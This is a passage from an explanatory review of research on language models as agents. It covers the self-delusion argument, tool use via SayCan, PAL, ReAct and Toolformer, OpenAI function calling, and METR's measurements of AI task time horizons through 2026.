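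Andreas's account and the self-delusion argument describe the same mechanism. Andreas notes that a model doesn't begin a text committed to any beliefs. It samples a word, and later words then have to fit an author who would have written it. If a model happens to write that the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is a certain study, it continues as an author who believes they are. Sampling a belief is enough to give it to the author, because he exists only in the text, but it doesn't make rutabagas sentient. Likewise, a model can become a character who is confident about the left door by writing as one, but this doesn't change where the treasure is.

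### Training on a model's own actions

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) accept that predictors simulate agents and ask why the simulated agents perform badly. Besides self-delusion, they identify predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses as if someone less competent were going to make its later moves.

Their example is a game of three rounds, with a choice between a diamond and a heart in each. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random, then asked for the first move of a player who wins. A quarter of all games start with a heart and win, and only an eighth consist of three diamonds, so the model picks a heart two times in three. This correctly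 predicts what winning random players do, but a heart is a bad move for the model because it would have followed a first diamond with two more and won.

Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The model now always wins after starting with a diamond, so diamonds are more common among its wins than among the random players' wins. The share of first-move diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure leads to an optimal strategy in finite games of this general form. TALM's training loop worked similarly, keeping the tool calls that led to correct answers and training on them.

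Douglas and colleagues also tested both failures in small networks. In the first experiment, a network learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from records of experts who knew the code. Ten positions of the code stayed the same and five changed from game to game, so the network couldn't know those five. The experts were always right when they flipped one of those switches, so the network predicted success after its own guesses too. The researchers measured the gap between its predictions of success and the truth, then trained it further on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The training corrected the network's expectations without making it much better at the task, because failing on one padlock didn't reveal the five changing positions in the next one's code.

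In their second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, asked it for a winner's moves, and then retrained it twice on games it had played against a random opponent. When the network moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decline only in the long run, so this doesn't refute it, but the improved play is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step.

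### What repairs the error

Ortega and colleagues propose interactive teaching as the remedy. The model makes its own choice, an expert who can see the hidden fact then says what they would have done, and training makes the expert's choice more probable. The model's choice stays in the context. Over many games, the model goes left about equally often whether the expert says "left" or "right", so it learns that its own choices are no evidence of where the treasure is. The drawback is that the expert has to be present. Recorded games can't replace the expert, because once the model chooses differently from the record, the record no longer shows what would have happened. Splicing in another game doesn't work either, since the treasure may have been elsewhere in that game.

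*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compared learning from records with learning through interaction. Its main test had five options and unreliable feedback, and ran for 2,000 steps. The interactive learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The learner trained on records matched the expert under some settings and failed completely under others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an option at random and repeated it for the rest of the game, so it was right a fifth of the time. In a simulated running task, the learner trained on records did worse when given a memory of its last five steps, because the memory included its own actions.

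The learner trained on records succeeded in a wider range of cases when the expert made more mistakes, because each choice was then weaker evidence of the correct action. In the door example, if the expert opened the correct door only 60 percent of the time, each choice of "left" would multiply the odds that left was correct by 1.5 instead of 9, and the evidence from the empty rooms would outweigh it.

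Records can also help when they come from people who didn't already know the answer. An explorer who opens the left door, sees an empty room and tries the right one has no hidden knowledge, so a model that predicts her moves learns to do the same. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested records of this kind in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, partly in reply to the self-delusion argument. Their expert faced five variables linked by cause and effect in a new pattern each time. It changed each variable to see what happened, then used what it found to maximise one of them. A network trained only to imitate these records could find and use a causal link that never occurred in them, and it earned close to the maximum reward.

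Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, on a puzzle described in text, in which the model must find out whether shape, colour or texture determines which object is correct. Given four worked examples, the model could carry out an experiment and use its result even when the relevant property had not mattered in any example, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues argue that web text contains many reports of people trying something and describing the outcome, as in scientific articles or accounts of debugging, and that these remain records of experiments even though the model only reads them. They still expect training through interaction to give more robust results.

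Reinforcement learning has the model act and rewards what works, so in principle it addresses the problem directly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on slot machines described in text. When one action appeared many times in the context, the 2-billion-parameter model repeated it 96 percent of the time, regardless of the reward. Reinforcement learning cut this repetition from 70 to 35 percent when the action had appeared up to ten times, but helped less when it had appeared more often. Supervised training on records of the UCB algorithm worked at least as well, bringing the model close to the algorithm's performance. UCB chooses using only past results, all of which are in the record, so its choices don't depend on hidden information that the model could misread.

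In the same tests the 27-billion-parameter model copied the most frequent action only 14 percent of the time, so this habit shrinks with scale. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) describe a habit that does not shrink. They had models keep a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list they had been given, and planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors a model's earlier turns contained, the more it made at turn 100, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history was clean. The models could see the whole list, so they weren't missing any fact about the world. A plausible reading is that a model treats a history full of mistakes as evidence of a careless author and continues the text as that author would.

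Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have shifted the models from continuing the context towards succeeding at the task. Their other, simpler explanation is that the models' earlier reasoning was removed from the context, and that they worked through each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models without such reasoning, which favours the simpler explanation or at least shows that the effect can be reduced without reinforcement learning.

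### A difference in kind or a gap in the data

The two calculations differ in kind. One estimates what is likely given that an expert took an action, and the other what is likely given that the model took it. But the networks that carry them out need not differ. Interactive teaching uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to the expert's next choice, and so does imitating UCB. A network trained in either way still predicts tokens, and it acts sensibly because its training data came from the right situations. Of the five questions, the argument bears on Origin but not on Operation. It shows an unusual gap in the data, which more records from well-informed experts would not fill.

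For a language model the gap is only partial, because pretraining text is mixed. An encyclopedia article or a finished program comes from someone who already knew the answer and left out how they found it, so a model learns from it to continue with confidence. A forum thread about a broken printer records guesses, failures and a fix, and from this a model learns to check and try again. Researchers began to measure how well base models recover from their own errors only in 2025 and 2026. Tools also help, since a search result or an error message usually gives fairly clear feedback. The self-delusion argument applies most strongly where an action produces little feedback, or feedback that is easy to misread.

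## 2022 to 2023: tool use by prompting and by self-generated training data

Self-delusion is a reason to expect particular mistakes from a text predictor that acts, but it doesn't tell us how well such a model does overall. In 2022 researchers began to measure this by connecting large pretrained models to robots, code interpreters and Wikipedia, with little more than a prompt to show the models what to do. In early 2023 a team at Meta went further and used next-token prediction to select the tool calls a model would learn to make. These results made tool use look like an extension of language modelling. The models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what models can do in 2026.

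### Robot skills and Python programs

SayCan comes closest to acting by prediction alone, because its language model chooses actions without writing anything. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". When a user asks for help, the harness reads off the probability that Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, assigns to each label as the next step of a reply beginning "I would: 1." A separate network looks at the camera image and estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each skill from its current position. The harness multiplies the two:

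$$\text{score}=P(\text{label}\mid\text{request, steps so far})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{label, current state})$$

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, the harness adds that skill's label to the reply, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. Suppose a user has spilled a drink, and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3 (the figures are invented). If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

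Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of them, and the robot completed 74 percent. When the researchers removed the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, correct plans fell to 67 percent. On the 11 instructions that depended most on the current state of the robot and the room, they fell from 64 to 18 percent. PaLM supplied general knowledge of what people do in kitchens but received no visual input from this one. Other networks, trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, controlled the robot's movements.

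A Python interpreter needs no such second network, because a program either runs or fails. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted Codex, OpenAI's model for code, with a few word problems solved as short programs. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these numbers in variables with names such as `bagel_cost` and calculates how much money she has left. The harness runs the finished program and reports the result, 8, without showing it to Codex.

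On GSM8K, the school-level problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected, Codex solved 72.0 percent by writing programs, 65.6 percent by reasoning in ordinary sentences and 19.7 percent by answering directly. The gap between programs and sentences widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 61.2 percent with programs and 23.1 percent with sentences. In 16 of 25 cases they compared by hand, the sentences were nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic and not in the reasoning.

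The interpreter accounted for most of the benefit. When Codex had to work out the output of its own programs, it solved only 23.2 percent of the original problems. But the wording of the programs mattered too. On puzzles about objects and dates, Gao and colleagues removed the comments from the example programs and replaced the variable names with random characters. These changes do not affect what a program computes, yet accuracy fell below what Codex achieved by reasoning in sentences. Codex apparently wrote better programs when the variable names resembled those in the code it had learned from, as one would expect if writing for a tool draws on the same knowledge as other writing.

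### Thoughts, actions and observations

A PAL program runs once, after the model has finished, whereas ReAct returns results to the model as it works. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), led by the same researcher as CALM, prompted PaLM with up to six worked examples that alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. A thought is text that has no effect outside the context. For questions about facts, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

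One of the examples in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. A person wrote its thoughts and actions. Here is the whole trace, with the wording condensed:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation range | Search: Colorado orogeny | An episode of mountain building in Colorado and surrounding areas |
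| 2 | This does not mention the eastern sector, so look that up | Look up: eastern sector | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Search for the High Plains and find their elevation | Search: High Plains | The name refers to one of two distinct land regions |
| 4 | Search for the American one instead | Search: High Plains (United States) | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet from east to west |
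| 5 | That is the answer | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | |

During a test, PaLM writes the thoughts and actions for a new question, and the harness supplies the observations. The trace also contains the reason for each step, which WebGPT's browsing records lacked. The second search for the High Plains follows from a result that the model can see, and the thought connects the two. Yao and colleagues added thoughts to help with planning, but thoughts also reduce the hidden knowledge in a demonstration, and hidden knowledge causes self-delusion.

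To find out which parts mattered, Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts, the actions or both from the same examples. They used four tests. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that require at least two Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER, it judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a paper and examining it under a lamp. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

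| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | | |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct's average there was 57. ReAct beat the actions-only prompts on all four tests, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning without a tool. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs to see why. Invented facts caused 56 percent of the failures of text-only reasoning and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed mostly through faulty reasoning (47 percent) and unhelpful search results (23 percent). It often repeated the same thoughts and actions, much as Schmied and colleagues' Gemma models later did. Combining the methods gave the best results. PaLM reached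 35.1 percent on HotpotQA when it switched to text-only reasoning after ReAct had run out of steps.

On the household and shopping tasks, prompting with one or two examples worked better than extensive task-specific training. The comparison system for ALFWorld, the household task, was trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task. This result supports the view that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to act, because a prompt can't teach PaLM everyday knowledge such as that lamps tend to stand on desks.

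*ReAct*'s explanation of its own success is less secure. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the test task. It finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts, and replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disturb the results. *ReAct*'s set-up is open to this objection because ALFWorld has six task types, and the examples for each game came from the same type as the game. Similarity cannot fully explain the result, since the actions-only prompts used the same example games and scored 45, compared with 71 for *ReAct*. But it may well explain why prompting did so well against trained systems, and it means that the prompt supplied much of the plan.

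Smaller models needed fine-tuning to benefit from ReAct. On HotpotQA, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse when prompted with ReAct than with any of the other three methods. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers. This made ReAct the best of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outscored every prompt given to the 540-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on reasoning and answers, helped much less. In the researchers' view, training without searches teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas training with searches teaches it how to find facts, which carries over to new questions.

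### Calls that make the next words easier to predict

In PAL and ReAct, people chose the tool and wrote examples for each task. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn for itself, from ordinary web text, when a tool is useful. Their principle was to place a call wherever its result would help the model predict the text that follows. They used GPT-J, a freely available model from 2021 with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a translator into English, and a calendar that returns the date.

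The method converts a collection of web pages into training data with calls in it:

1. For each tool, the researchers write a prompt with an instruction and two to five short texts into which a person has inserted calls. In one of them, a question to the question-answering system about where Joe Biden was born stands just before "Scranton". GPT-J receives this prompt followed by a page from the web.
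2. At every position in the page, a program reads off the probability that GPT-J gives to the marker that opens a call. By default it keeps the positions where this is above 5 percent, up to five per text.
3. At each of these positions GPT-J writes up to five different calls.
4. The program executes all of them and records the results.
5. It measures how much each result helps GPT-J predict the following tokens, and discards calls that fall short of a threshold.
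6. It inserts the surviving calls and their results into the page, and GPT-J trains on the new text with the same loss as in pretraining.

Step 5 contains the central idea. Let $x_i$ be the first token after the call and $\mathbf{z}$ some text placed in front of the page. The loss on the coming tokens is

$$L_i(\mathbf{z})=-\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_{j-i}\,\log P(x_j\mid\mathbf{z},x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

The weights $w$ are 1/3 for the next token, then 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and zero after that, so only five tokens count. The program computes this loss with nothing in front ($\varepsilon$), with the call alone ($c$), and with the call and its result ($c,r$). It keeps the call if

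$$\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\,L_i(c)\big)-L_i(c,r)\ \geq\ \tau$$

The threshold τ is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which yielded fewer usable calls. Because the weights add up to 1, a saving of 1.0 means the coming tokens become about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted average. The comparison with the call alone ensures that the formula measures only what the tool's result adds. This is necessary because GPT-J has the whole page as input when it writes a call, including the text that follows, so a question may already contain the words it is meant to help predict.

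Take the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with the call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29". The calculator returns 0.29. Suppose that GPT-J assigns the following probabilities to "29", and that the call makes no difference to the four tokens after it:

| Text in front | Probability of "29" | Loss | Loss × 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.30 |
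| the call without its result | 0.03 | 3.51 | 1.17 |
| the call and the result | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The call lowers the loss from 1.17 to 0.07, a reduction of about 1.1, so the program keeps it. If GPT-J could already estimate the percentage well enough to give "29" a probability of 0.4, the same call would lower the loss by only 0.23, and the program would discard it. The filter therefore selects calls that help this particular network predict the text, which may differ from the calls a person would find useful.

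Schick and colleagues publish some of the scores. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, even though the 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02, so it did not help. The scores can also be misleading. For a web page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", GPT-J searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got back a passage about a pop single from 1971. The passage contained nothing relevant, but the call scored 0.92, just below the threshold. Useful calls were rare for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand calculator examples.

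After training, the harness runs the tool when the model writes the arrow that separates a call from its result, as it did with the result marker in TALM.

### How much the calls helped

Schick and colleagues tested the finished model, Toolformer, on questions without any examples in the prompt, and compared it with the unmodified GPT-J and the original GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, and the last column shows the percentage on which Toolformer called the relevant tool. For facts, arithmetic and general questions, that last percentage is for the whole group of tests that includes the one in the table.

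| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 | Tool and share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 | question answering, 98.1% |
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 | calculator, 97.9% |
| General questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 | Wikipedia search, 99.3% |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 | calendar, 54.8% |
| Facts that change over time (TempLAMA) | 13.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 | calendar, 0.2% |

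With a calculator, the small model did almost three times as well as GPT-3 on arithmetic. GPT-3 stayed well ahead on general questions, because the search engine often returned irrelevant passages and Toolformer could not rephrase a query or read further results. The calendar helped with questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, but Toolformer could not combine it with other tools. To find which club a footballer plays for, the best approach would be to get the date and then ask about that date, but the harness allowed only one call per item. The training data also contained no chains of calls, because GPT-J had written each call independently.

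The very high shares in the table are partly due to the harness, which started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the harness required the marker to be the most likely token, Toolformer called a tool on 40.3 percent of the T-REx items and scored 47.8. On WebQuestions, another set of general questions, it called one on just 8.5 percent of items and gained almost nothing. Under this stricter rule, the model used tools much less than was good for its score, but it mostly skipped the calls it needed least. On the T-REx items it answered without a call, it was right 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent over all items when it had no tools.

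Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure on four GPT-2 models. Tools made little difference to models below about 775 million parameters, except for the Wikipedia search, which is probably the easiest to use. Researchers disagree about whether such thresholds are real jumps in ability, and the evidence for this one comes from a handful of model sizes.

### What prediction selected and what people supplied

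TALM had also learned from its own calls, but it kept those that led to correct answers, so it needed questions with known answers. Toolformer's filter needs only text, because it uses the pretraining loss to determine which calls are worth making. GPT-J was unlikely to have learned the skill from examples in its pretraining text, which predates the spread of tool-call transcripts. Schick and colleagues placed the call before the page's text when measuring the loss, since a call in the middle of a sentence would not have matched anything in the pretraining data. Learning to make calls did not weaken ordinary text prediction. With calls switched off, Toolformer predicted web text and Wikipedia articles as accurately as a GPT-J trained on the same pages without calls.

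On the question of Origin, this is strong evidence that a text predictor can learn simple tool use without a large set of human records of tool use and without rewards for completing tasks. It doesn't show that the ability was already there, since GPT-J produced many useless calls and needed the filter and further training. People also chose and built the tools, invented the notation, wrote the demonstrations and set the thresholds. They decided which pages to search for each tool, such as pages with at least three numbers for the calculator, and wrote the harness that made the model call tools more often.

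A deeper limit is that a call passes only if its result makes existing text more predictable. This works for a calculator or a search engine, but sending an email or deleting a file does little to help a model predict the next words of a web page, however useful the action may be. All five of Toolformer's tools compute or look something up, and none is an action tool in Wang and colleagues' terms. This kind of prediction loss can teach a model to gather information for its writing. To learn which changes to make in the world, the model would need a different signal, such as a record of someone making them or a reward for the outcome.

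Later work also found the gains harder to reproduce in a stronger model. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-trained Llama 3 models descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, but no examples. The 8-billion-parameter model made many valid calls but scored 64.2 percent on GSM8K with tools and 66.9 percent when it reasoned without them. A model has little to gain from a tool when it already knows the answer, and it can still misuse the tool. Training the model on its own successful attempts, selected by their answers, raised its score by 3.7 percent on questions about obscure subjects and had mixed effects elsewhere.

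### GPT-4, open models and a standard format

By the spring of 2023, models differed greatly in how well they could use tools from a description alone. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gave models documentation for functions in ordinary software and asked them to write the function calls that would carry out a request. On a tool for finding houses for sale, OpenAI's new GPT-4 succeeded in 77 percent of cases. StarCoder, an open model for code, succeeded in 7 percent, and two other open models, LLaMA and CodeGen, failed every time.

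The open models made three kinds of error with a weather tool. They called the wrong function or one that didn't exist, filled in the wrong values, or surrounded the code with prose that the harness could not run. GPT-4 never chose the wrong function with this tool. It could often pick the right one even without documentation, so Xu and colleagues suggested that it had learned about such functions in training. That is plausible for a public weather service, and it would mean that part of GPT-4's lead came from knowledge of the functions rather than general skill with tools.

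Xu and colleagues closed much of the gap by fine-tuning the open models on examples made from templates, which paired a request with the correct calls and were filled in automatically with different values. They also added instructions and three relevant examples to each prompt. The preparation took a developer about a day per tool. On the house-search tool, LLaMA rose from 0 to 87 percent, while GPT-4, with the same prompt but no fine-tuning, reached 98 percent. On the weather tool, LLaMA got every case right.

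Results were different on tasks that required more than choosing a function and copying values into it. For example, to change the price of beef in a spreadsheet, a model has to work out which cell contains that price. On such spreadsheet tasks, GPT-4 scored 5.7 percent without examples in its prompt and 68.6 percent with them, while the best fine-tuned open model scored 21.2 percent. A small amount of training could therefore teach a model names and formats, but it could not make up for weaker reasoning. Xu and colleagues were also surprised to find that open models fine-tuned to follow instructions on conventional language tasks were no better at using tools than their base models.

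Meanwhile, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023) introduced tools that let ChatGPT look up recent information, run computations and use other companies' services. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI itself provided a web browser and a code interpreter. Plugins could also take limited actions for a user, which went beyond the reading and quoting that WebGPT had done fifteen months earlier.

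In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to the interface developers use to access its models. A developer describes the available functions, and the model either replies in prose or returns a function's name and arguments in JSON, a standard data format. OpenAI had fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise when to call a function and to write the call correctly. Developers no longer had to teach the format with examples in every prompt, as Yao and colleagues had done. But a commercial model's success with tools now reflected both its pretraining and this extra training. Measuring how much pretraining alone contributes would require tests on base models, which researchers carried out in 2025 and 2026.

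## 2019 to 2026: whether the growth of agent ability was gradual and foreseen

In 2021 GPT-3, told to buy a pair of earphones, got stuck on Walmart's privacy policy. By early 2026 the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person most of a day. A sudden gain in this ability would suggest that developers had added something text prediction lacks. Steady growth fits better with the view that tool use extends text prediction, though it can still end in something different in kind. Even steady growth can go unforeseen, because it is easy to overlook while ability is close to zero, and a forecaster can be right about the direction but wrong by years about the date.

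### Measuring ability in human time

Most benchmarks cannot compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, because the older model scores zero on a test hard enough for the newer one. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addressed this problem by measuring task length in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

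Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. One of the one-minute tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that applies them. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the model has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

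Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, which took them 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where nobody had a usable time. Each model then tried each task about eight times, in a harness that let it run Python code and operating-system commands. A program scored the results. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

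$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. A β of 0.86 (with natural logarithms) is typical of the models tested. With that β and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives a model an 80 percent chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a five-hour task.

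GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential curve fitted the points far better than a straight line. The horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

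### How far the measurements reach

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table gives some of the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and one later estimate reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
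| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The intervals widen towards the bottom because the set has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

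The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the time horizon estimated for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts, and a consistent error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if better engineers attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

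How smooth the growth looks also depends on the unit used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on METR's tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for an AI, then compared this with how long the task takes a human. Difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but the models of 2023 and 2024 mostly fell within this flat stretch, so a modest gain in ability could move them a long way along METR's scale.

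The tasks are also cleaner than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a limited resource or a situation that keeps changing. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. However, models improved just as fast on messy tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points on both messy and clean ones between January 2023 and May 2025.

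More recent evidence gives a reason to doubt how much of the measured ability carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Much of this gap comes from comparing different models, but the factor is still large, at 33, when Naam matches them. The 26.7 hours is also a reconstruction from other benchmark scores, not a measurement. Naam's figures contain no sudden jump, and they indicate that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

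METR has reached a similar view of what its older tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

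### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did in these tests

The early part of the curve has a more serious weakness as evidence of whether the ability to act grew gradually, because the models released before 2023 barely acted. Kwa and colleagues wrote the 66 single-step items to be able to include these models at all. For each item, the model received a prompt with some examples and gave one answer, with no tools and no results to respond to.

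GPT-2's context was too short for the harness, so Kwa and colleagues did not run it on HCAST or RE-Bench and entered a zero for every task. They considered this safe because GPT-3, which is far more capable, scored zero. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they ran davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as its equivalent, and they used a similar stand-in for GPT-3.5. The table gives average success rates in percent.

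| Model | Single-step items | HCAST tasks, in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40 | 0 (assumed) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100 | 38 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 100 | 54 |
| o3 (April 2025) | | 65 |

GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is based on questions such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Its score of 40 percent is not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing on the multiple-choice items. The low scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 reflect their knowledge of software but don't show whether either model could carry out a plan.

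GPT-3's score of zero is also hard to interpret because it may partly reflect errors in notation. In one run, after a reminder to put the tool's name in angle brackets, GPT-3 produced lines such as `bash > touch test.txt`. The command was sensible, but the harness couldn't execute it in that notation. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, as with WebGPT, would probably have taught GPT-3 the notation, and it might then have scored a little above zero on the shortest tasks.

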